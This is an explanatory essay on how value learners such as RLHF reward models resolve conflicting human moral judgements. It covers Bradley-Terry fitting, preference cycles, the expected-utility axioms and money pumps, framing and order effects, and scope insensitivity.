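# Which human moral intuitions survive when learned values are forced into coherence

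## What does it mean to force learned values into coherence?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, ratings or stated judgements and then act on the result, instead of following a list of values written by a programmer. Such a system is called a value learner. The motive is that a very capable machine would do what its program specified, which could poorly match what people intended, as Nate Soares warned in a paper announced in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody has managed to write human values out in full. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the field moved from writing rules to learning from examples because people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling it out.

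The examples a system learns values from contradict each other, because people disagree and a single person often gives inconsistent answers. A system that has to act must settle these conflicts, usually by fitting one utility function, a numerical scale on which one outcome scores higher than another exactly when the person prefers it. No such scale can match contradictory judgements, so fitting one overrules some of them. This is one form of coherence pressure, which is anything in training or reflection that rewards values for being more consistent or more systematic. Some of the overruled judgements are surely mistakes, but others may reflect things people care about.

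### Fitting one scale to many choices

The most familiar value learner is the reward model behind a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses and pick the better one, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The statistical core is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every option a score u and assumes that

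P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

The formula attributes inconsistent answers to chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain that researchers adopt it because people are "noisy and/or inconsistent" in their feedback. The formula treats conflicting answers as imprecise measurements of one underlying scale, and an even split between two options as a sign that they rank almost equally on it.

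Suppose a charity asks many people to choose, two options at a time, between treating one sick child in their own town (A), ten in a distant part of their country (B) and two hundred on another continent (C). People tend to favor children who are nearer, so 70% choose A over B and 70% choose B over C. But the difference in numbers is much larger between A and C, and 60% choose C over A. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.134 for A, 0 for B and −0.134 for C.

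| Comparison | People who chose the first option | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fitted ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts the majority that preferred two hundred children to one. This follows from a theorem that Halpern and colleagues prove. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must equal its observed average win rate, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the fit ranks options by how often they win on average. This is the voting rule known as the Borda count. Here A wins 55% of the time, B 50% and C 45%.

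The result depends on how often the charity asks each question. If it asks about C and A three times as often as about each of the other pairs, the same percentages produce the reverse ranking of C, B, A. The ranking switches at twice as often, where all three options tie. So how often each question is asked determines whether the preference for the near or the concern for numbers survives, even if nobody's opinion changes. Many developers also reduce each comparison to its majority winner before fitting. Here that gives a three-way tie, because every option wins one contest and loses one.

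Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for whether a single scale can reproduce a set of choices. When each percentage is converted to log odds, the sum around every circle of comparisons must be zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The charity's figures are 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41, which sum to 2.1. Xing also shows that when preferences are weak, fitting a single scale amounts to a projection that removes the circular part of the preferences. In the charity's case, this removes about 0.7 from each figure, more than the fit keeps.

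Researchers disagree about whether the discarded part is noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a training method in which a language model judges pairs of answers, and it treats judgements that appear in many cycles as likely errors to remove. That makes sense if a correct ranking exists and the judge sometimes makes mistakes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests instead that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, which is how the charity's cycle arose. Xing found cycles larger than sampling error in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, so random mistakes cannot fully explain the cycles there.

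Everyone in the charity's survey could have been consistent. If 40% of people rank the options A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the last 30% rank them C, A, B, the percentages come out exactly as above. This is Condorcet's paradox. Siththaranjan and colleagues call both irrationality and disagreement "hidden context", because both affect the answers but are not visible to the learner. A learner trained only on pooled choices cannot distinguish people who are inconsistent from people who disagree with each other.

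One proposed repair is to require the fit to respect the majority ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines this property precisely, but it applies only when majority preferences form a ranking, which rules out cycles.

How inconsistent people look also depends partly on the outcome description, the choice of which features make two outcomes count as different. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study reward models that first compress each response into a set of features. A crude compression loses real preferences by lumping different options together, while a finer one separates them but can expose preference cycles that no scale can fit. In their experiments, total error was often lowest somewhere in between.

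### Two kinds of coherence, and truth

Formal coherence means obeying the axioms of logic, probability and preference. The charity's figures violate one of these axioms, transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Systematic coherence is a stronger requirement, that judgements about cases agree with a small set of general principles that explain them. Philosophers pursue it when they seek reflective equilibrium, adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they agree.

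Values can easily be formally coherent without being systematically coherent. Suppose someone thinks saving ten lives is exactly as good as saving a thousand. A utility function can give both outcomes the same score without creating a cycle. But if the same person also holds that every life counts equally, the judgement conflicts with the principle, and they have to give up one or add an exception. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise preference-based methods for missing systematic coherence. A preference ordering can record that someone ranks honesty above comfort, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible.

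A Bradley-Terry fit therefore exerts mostly formal pressure. It probably also exerts a little systematic pressure, because a reward model has to score responses that no rater saw, and it can do so only by finding regularities in the rated ones.

Neither kind of coherence amounts to truth. Someone who wanted as much suffering as possible, and ranked every outcome accordingly, would break no axiom, and one short principle would explain all of their judgements. If there are moral truths, incoherence can show that a set of judgements contains a mistake, but not which judgement is wrong.

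### Moral intuitions and the candidates for removal

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems correct before anyone gives reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt illustrates this with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most people condemn the act immediately, then offer reasons that the story has ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects.

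Researchers now collect such judgements partly with machines in mind. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Whether a repairman or a robot stood at the switch, 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train. When the description added that company engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. The deaths are the same in every version, so a learner that records only the deaths will treat these answers as inconsistent. If it also records who programmed the robot, it can treat them as answers to different questions. Each participant read only one version, so the experiment does not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. Chen and Xie grant that such data cannot establish moral truths.

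Five groups of intuitions seem most vulnerable when learned values are forced into coherence. Scope insensitivity is valuing a benefit nearly the same however many individuals it reaches. Proximity bias is giving individuals more weight because they are near in space or time. Partiality is giving more weight to people with whom one has a special relationship, such as one's children or friends. Rules against harming forbid injuring one person even when doing so would spare several others. Judgements about large populations include the widespread conviction that an enormous number of lives barely worth living would be no better than a smaller number of very good ones.

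### Why behaviour cannot separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a learner cannot sort these into biases and values just by watching people, however long it watches. The paper splits a person into a reward function, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into action and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The result holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

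Even so, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. More observation would not help, since the behaviour has already been observed in full.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd pairings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation, and by that measure the absurd ones are very simple. One says that the person wants nothing and acts from blind habit. Another says that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds. Both are short to write once the behaviour is known. A believable account of a human being is long because it must specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate and why it sways them less for wine. Reversing the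 signs of a believable reward function and its planner together also produces an explanation about as simple as the original, in which the person hates everything they appear to love and gets every decision wrong.

The first half of the argument is a proof. The second is weaker because it depends on choosing a reasonable programming language in which to measure length, and the paper presents the claim that believable accounts are far from the simplest as a conjecture with qualitative support. The sign reversal is a serious problem even without that conjecture.

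People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they did not get from observation alone. A learner needs such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They add that proposals for finding the right assumptions, including reflective equilibrium, have all been underdefined and disputed.

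Indifference to numbers can have more than one explanation, and the one a learner adopts affects what it does. Suppose a woman gives £20 to an appeal for ten children and £20 to an appeal for ten thousand. She may care about each child but fail to take in large numbers, or she may want to do her part for a good cause regardless of how many children it helps. Both explanations predict the same donations. A learner that adopts the first will send her money where it reaches the most children, while one that adopts the second has no reason to. The same ambiguity appears in Xing's model, where the log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the attention paid to a difference and the value of that difference. If the default is zero and the choices split evenly, that product is zero whether she overlooked the difference or did not care about it.

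Richer evidence helps somewhat. Xing points to response times and eye movements as signs of attention, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) also finds that passive observation is not enough to identify a person's bias. A researcher might put the two appeals side by side and see whether the woman changes her mind. But treating her side-by-side answer as her real value requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that each attempt by economists to remove bias from preferences relies on an outside judgement about which conditions distort a choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) presents a training method that gives less weight to answers a language model has flagged as biased. It reports better reward learning and also warns of paternalism.

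### Preference as a thin stand-in for value

The discussion so far has treated preferences as a stand-in for values, as most of the field does. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 87% relied on maximising a utility function.

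Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had already argued that preferences, as economists use the term, leave out too much to stand in for human values. He considers this a more serious problem than the familiar objection that people violate the axioms of utility theory. A preference in this sense is a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a choice, and he lists four omissions. It cannot represent inner conflict, as in the addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it, or the three-year-olds who keep pointing at the tray with more treats although they know they will receive the other one. It ignores experience, including the difference between craving something and enjoying it. It does not explain how values change. It also gives no guidance in new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner owned the air above his land without limit, but when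 aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court had to ask what that ownership was for, which a ranking of preferences does not specify.

Sotala himself proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has previously found reward, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records this largely as positive or negative feeling attached to the concept. He concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. Its emphasis on enjoyment over craving also rests on his intuition that the values that matter are the ones people like having, which is again a normative assumption.

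Sotala expects people's values to conflict, and suggests that a learner could predict how a given person would resolve a conflict after reflecting on it. This is similar to, but less ambitious than, coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after learning and thinking more. But Sotala sees no reason to expect reflection to lead to a single answer. When it settles one dilemma, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken and so carry less weight in the next dilemma where they matter. Two people who start with the same intuitions could therefore end up with different values because they met the same problems in a different order.

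## What do the axioms of coherence forbid, and what do they leave alone?

The standard definition of formal coherence comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It consists of four axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with a single prize. The table's wording of the axioms follows Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), and most of its examples of preferences that break them come from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

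| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, a person ranks at least one as high as the other | Being unable to compare an apple with an orange, which differs from being indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | Anyone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
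| Independence | Anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (otherwise Z) | Preferring a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
| Continuity | For anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z beats Y, and Y beats some other gamble between them | Preferring two candy bars to one, but refusing any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second |

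The theorem is that a person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The axioms put almost no limit on the values u assigns to outcomes. A person can value a neighbour's life at ten times a stranger's and still obey all four axioms. Continuity does rule out one familiar moral view, that some losses take absolute priority over others. Someone violates continuity if they would refuse even the tiniest risk of a death, no matter how many headaches taking that risk would cure.

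### What breaking the axioms costs

One reason to obey these axioms is that they seem obviously right. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* lists the transitivity of "better than" among its sample intuitions, alongside cases about runaway trolleys and drowning children. If that were the only support for transitivity, a conflict between it and a moral judgement would be one intuition against another. Philosophers have therefore looked for an independent argument, and the best known is the money pump.

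Gustafsson's version has a job candidate in 1955 and a greedy dean. The candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because a small rise does not make up for the lower rank. But she prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is large. Starting with the full professorship, she pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. She ends up with the job she started with and $60 less.

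A candidate who knew the dean's plan would stop after the first swap, so this pump catches only people who do not look ahead. Gustafsson gives another that catches people who do. The dean makes up to three offers, each only if she has refused the one before:

1. She pays $20, keeps the full professorship and hears no more offers.
2. She swaps the full professorship for the associate post.
3. She swaps the full professorship for the assistant post.

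She reasons backwards from the third offer. She would accept it, since she prefers assistant to full, so refusing the second offer would leave her an assistant professor. She would rather be an associate, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave her an associate. She prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so she pays. She could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she knows her preferences would lead her to accept the second.

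The argument assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, and that a choice should depend only on the options still open. It does not assume that such deans exist. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of never meeting one.

A similar argument, the Dutch book, applies to beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a river has a 60% chance of flooding this year and also a 60% chance of not flooding. They should regard 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it floods, and for a bet that pays £1 if it does not. Together the bets cost £1.20 and pay exactly £1 either way. As Thornley points out, Dutch books constrain only degrees of belief, not preferences. So a value learner can make its probabilities consistent without giving up any moral judgement.

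### Judgements that change with the wording

Formal coherence most clearly forbids judgements that depend on how a question is worded. The most famous example is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, which *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group took the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

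Someone who would answer both ways prefers the certain option to the gamble and the gamble to the certain option, and no utility function can represent both preferences. Coherence requires giving up one of the two answers but does not determine which. If a learner pooled equal numbers of answers to each wording, 47% would favour the certain option, and the learner would choose the gamble. If two-thirds of the answers came from the wording about saving lives, 55% would favour the certain option, and the learner would choose it.

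The order in which people read cases affects their moral judgments, as wording does. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read about a stranger buying the car first and a friend second, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when they read about the friend first.

Expertise does not seem to reduce order effects on moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported a stable prior opinion, or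 expertise on the specific issue, were affected as much as the rest.

One result from the 2012 study is especially relevant to systematic coherence, the attempt to bring judgements about cases into line with general principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who had first read cases where the death was a side effect, 62% said it was, compared with 46% of those who had first read cases where the death was a means. Among non-academics, the order made a difference of only 7 points, in the opposite direction. The philosophers may have been adjusting the principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. If so, the arbitrary order of the cases affected their verdicts, and matching the principle to those verdicts passed the effect on to the principle.

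### How much of moral judgement this removes

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, tried to estimate how often framing changes people's moral judgements. She subtracted the percentage of people who made a judgement under one frame from the percentage who made it under the other. In the car experiment the difference is 22 points, so she infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. That figure averaged 80% across the studies she collected. She considers that probably reliable enough for a moral intuition to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it.

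McDonald and colleagues rightly object to this method. If some people switch from yes to no while others switch from no to yes, the two groups partly cancel out in the subtraction. The difference is therefore the smallest share of people who could have changed their answer, so 80% is an upper limit on stability. Testing the same people under both frames avoids the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

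McDonald and colleagues' own meta-analysis covers 109 articles and 49,564 participants, and is limited to wordings that stress gains or losses. In experiments that gave each frame to a different group, they found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger effects. On a question that divides people about evenly, 0.50 corresponds to a difference of roughly 20 percentage points between the groups, and 0.22 to roughly 9. So the two reviews disagree less about the size of the effect than about how unstable a belief can be and still be justified. McDonald and colleagues think that even a little instability may be too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

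Order also affects some moral judgements more than others. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello that Demaree-Cotton includes, 94% of people accepted diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one when they read that case first, but only 78% did when they had first read about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Verdicts on pushing the man hardly changed, with 46% accepting it in one order and 48% in the other. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that, in general, order affects only judgements about acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when a case they find unacceptable comes immediately before.

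A learner that gave more weight to stable judgements would therefore keep people's views about pushing the man and lower its confidence that diverting the trolley is permissible. That would favour rules against harming over concern for how many people are saved, which is perhaps the opposite of what one would expect from enforcing consistency. But stability is weak evidence of truth, since prejudices can be very stable.

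Demaree-Cotton expects smaller framing effects on everyday moral questions, where people hold firmer views than they do about trolleys. This is plausible, although the philosophers with stable opinions are some evidence against it. Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change how strongly people hold their verdicts even when the verdicts stay the same, an effect that counting verdicts misses. A learner that uses strength of feeling to choose between conflicting judgements would still be sensitive to framing in these cases.

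Discarding judgements that change with the framing of a question would remove some answers on almost every topic researchers have tested, but only a minority of answers on most topics. It would not eliminate any of the five groups of intuitions that seem most vulnerable. To eliminate one of those groups, a learner would need to find inconsistency in judgements that stay the same however the question is worded.

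### Which outcomes count as the same

Framing effects break the axioms only because most people agree that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome. (Some psychologists disagree, since a speaker's choice of words can convey extra information.) In other cases, people don't agree on whether two outcomes are the same, and the philosopher John Broome made this problem central to his account of rationality in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

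His example, which Gustafsson also discusses, is a man choosing a holiday. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and mountaineering to staying home because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle. But he can reply that staying home when he could have gone to Rome is a different outcome from staying home when he could have gone mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

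Anyone can make this reply about any cycle. The dean's candidate could insist that a full professorship is a different outcome when the alternative is an assistant post. If every difference in circumstances makes a different outcome, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome concluded that consistency has no force until someone decides which differences a person may reasonably care about. Gustafsson agrees that there must be a limit, and proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

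A value learner must make a substantive judgement about values whenever it chooses which details to include in an outcome description, and the axioms cannot supply that judgement. If the description includes every detail, the learner will find no mistakes to correct.

The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known moral example in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. Many people would agree with her. Yet if both outcomes have a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is no better than choosing Ann.

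The conflict with independence is direct. Call the fair toss L.

1. The doctor prefers L to giving Ann the kidney. Independence lets us mix both options with an equal chance of Ben getting it, and the preference must stay the same. The first mixture, M, gives Ben a 3/4 chance and Ann a 1/4 chance. The second is L. So she must prefer M to L.
2. She also prefers L to giving Ben the kidney. Mixing both options with an equal chance of L turns the first into L and the second into M. So she must prefer L to M.

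A doctor who is indifferent between giving a kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben cannot also prefer to toss a coin for it, so a taste for fair lotteries breaks the independence axiom. The usual reply is to make "was treated fairly" part of the outcome. Ann receiving the kidney after a fair toss might have a utility of 1.2, and Ann receiving it because the doctor picked her a utility of 1, with the same values for Ben. The toss then has a utility of 1.2, and preferring it no longer breaks the axiom. This also explains why the doctor does not toss again when Ben loses and asks for another try. If she simply preferred tossing to choosing, she would keep tossing forever, but once Ann has won fairly, another toss adds no fairness.

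The repair creates a technical problem. The theorem assumes that people have preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to receive the kidney by a fair toss. That lottery is impossible, because a fair toss gives Ben a chance, so some of the comparisons that would test the doctor's consistency cannot be made.

### The Allais pattern in lives

The most discussed objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. He posed it in terms of money, but it can also be posed in terms of lives. For example, an agency must choose between rescue plans, and the number of people each plan saves depends on which of 100 tickets is drawn.

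| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Plan 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Plan 4 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

Allais's pattern is to prefer Plan 1 to Plan 2, because it is certain to save a thousand people, and Plan 4 to Plan 3, because failure is likely either way and Plan 4 might save many more. Each choice seems sensible. But Plans 1 and 2 do equally well on tickets 12–100, and so do Plans 3 and 4, so independence requires the agency to ignore those tickets. Without them, choosing between Plans 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Plans 3 and 4. The first preference requires 0.11u(1,000) to be greater than 0.10u(5,000) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

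Gustafsson's reply is another money pump. Suppose the agency has Plan 4 and will first learn whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the agency may switch from a 10/11 chance of saving 5,000 people to saving 1,000 for certain. An agency that values certainty will switch. It foresees that switching would turn Plan 4 into Plan 3, which it likes less, so it pays a fee now to have the offer withdrawn, although it could have kept Plan 4 for free by declining the offer. Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for people with Allais's preferences who would not switch.

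Whether the fee is wasted again depends on how the outcomes are described. If the agency minds abandoning people it could certainly have saved, the fee buys the assurance that it will never have to refuse a certain rescue. This concern is easier to defend if the thousand are particular people who are expecting help than if they are a statistic. Gustafsson rejects some replies of this kind, arguing that once an option has gone, it is irrational to care for its own sake that one could have had it, just as it is irrational to care about sunk costs. But the same reasoning, applied generally, would also count against Diamond's doctor. Ben's chance has gone once the coin has landed, yet most people think he has less to complain about than if he had never had one.

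### Goods that people cannot compare

Completeness seems the easiest axiom to reject. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what he calls a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent. Such gaps seem common in moral life. A city council choosing between saving an ancient forest and saving a dying language may prefer neither, and adding £1 to the forest option would not change that.

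Thornley disputes a common argument in AI safety. Its first premise is that mathematical theorems prove any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. He examined the theorems people cite and found that none of them establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function but does not address whether an agent loses by breaking them. The complete class theorem does concern losing strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that breaking the axioms leads to a loss, but they are not theorems, because they need extra assumptions that could be false.

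In the simplest money pump against incomplete preferences, a person is offered a swap of the egg for the album, and then of the album for the egg minus a dollar. Someone with a preference gap between the egg and the album might accept both offers and end up a dollar down. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who has given up the egg refuses the egg minus a dollar. He proves that if an agent can look ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, the policy protects it from every pump against incompleteness and never requires it to act against its preferences.

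Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He objects that once the person has given up the egg, taking the egg minus a dollar is not irrational, since the person does not prefer the album to it. A cautious person should therefore refuse the first swap, but he constructs a longer money pump in which this caution leads the person to pay at the start.

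Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced machines will do. A designer could build a machine that follows Thornley's policy whether or not rationality requires it, so Thornley seems to have the stronger argument on his own question.

He goes too far, however, in suggesting that if the case for completeness fails, money pumps establish none of the other axioms either. Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of those axioms do depend on completeness, but his pumps against cycles like the job candidate's and against Allais's pattern do not, so an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to avoid both.

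Philosophers also disagree about whether gaps can stay harmless. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, starts from the principle that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. He argues that any plausible decision theory combining this principle with incomplete preferences violates transitivity, and that this exposes the agent to a more serious money pump. If he is right, one of the conditions in Thornley's proof is hard to meet. But van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, analyse arguments that infer gaps from tests like the extra dollar, and conclude that such gaps need not prevent rational choice.

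Most value learners do not allow for incomparable options. If people divide evenly between the forest and the language, a Bradley-Terry model records a tie, and a system that maximises the model's scores would then let the language die for an extra £1. Researchers could check for incomparability by adding a small bonus that people plainly want to one option and asking again. If the answers still divide evenly, people probably find the options incomparable rather than equally good.

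## Does insensitivity to numbers survive?

The best-known evidence of scope insensitivity comes from research that Exxon funded after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. The company expected officials to assess part of the damage by contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay to protect something they may never see or use. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people say they would pay more to prevent more harm.

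At two shopping malls near Atlanta, 1,205 adults filled out a questionnaire on how much they would pay for rules requiring covers over ponds of waste oil, which kill migrating waterfowl that land in them. Each adult read one of three versions, which differed only in whether the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Answers analysed |
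|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The means are imprecise because individual answers ranged from $0 to $1,550. The published standard deviations are consistent with a true rise of up to about $37 between the smallest number of birds and the largest. If people valued every bird equally, the amount they offered would rise a hundredfold. A companion experiment on oil spills found a similar result: people offered no more to limit the damage from all spills than from small spills alone.

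### Why the answers barely rise

One explanation is that people respond to a mental image. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that people often value a set of things by how they feel about a typical member, and neglect the set's size. A person who pictures one bird struggling in oil has the same picture in mind whether the questionnaire mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. There is a loose parallel in some AI models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* that the number of lives at stake affected several older models' responses when a dilemma was presented as text, but much less when it was presented as an image.

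Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people in these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. Kahneman and colleagues report some evidence for this from a study in which 1,441 museum visitors judged 37 public issues, such as the threat to the peregrine falcon from pollution. Some visitors said what they would pay, and others rated how satisfying a contribution would be. The two rankings of the issues correlated at 0.84, close to the highest value that the reliability of the measures allowed. But the amounts visitors said they would pay correlated equally well with ratings of political support, so the result does not show that satisfaction in particular explains them. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that all these answers express one underlying feeling about the issue.

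Defenders of contingent valuation blame the surveys. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, wrote in a foreword to its second edition that people who see only one number face a harder test than shoppers, who can compare options. The dollar figures also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In the oil spill experiment, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when asked yes or no, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. Some economists point instead to limited incomes, which explain why nobody would pay a hundred times as much for a hundred times the birds but hardly explain why the typical answer stayed at $25.

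What a value learner should do depends on the explanation, as it did with the woman who gave £20 to each appeal. If people are responding to an image, the learner should correct for the number they failed to take in. If they are buying satisfaction, they may be getting exactly what they want, which is not mainly to save birds. If the survey is at fault, the answers are poor evidence of any value.

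### Shares and single victims

People do respond strongly to the share of those at risk whom they can save. Saving six patients out of six attracts more support than saving six out of a hundred, perhaps because six seems insignificant next to a hundred. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies with 9,187 participants on what makes people want to help. When people saw only one project, the share rescued was the easiest of the tested features to evaluate.

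A preference for saving a larger share of a group is hard to make coherent, because the share depends on where someone draws the group's boundary. If a hospital has a hundred dying patients and six of them are on one ward, saving those six means saving all the dying patients on the ward but only 6% of those in the hospital. The same people live and die in both descriptions. A learner could keep the preference only where the boundary itself matters, as it might if the six were the last speakers of a language.

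The identifiable victim effect is the supposed tendency to give more to a person identified by name or photograph than to people known only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, took it as a sign that donors do not value lives consistently. Two recent replications did not find it. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the 2007 work and found no effect; their upper estimate was 0.3% of the variation in giving. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no difference in giving between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

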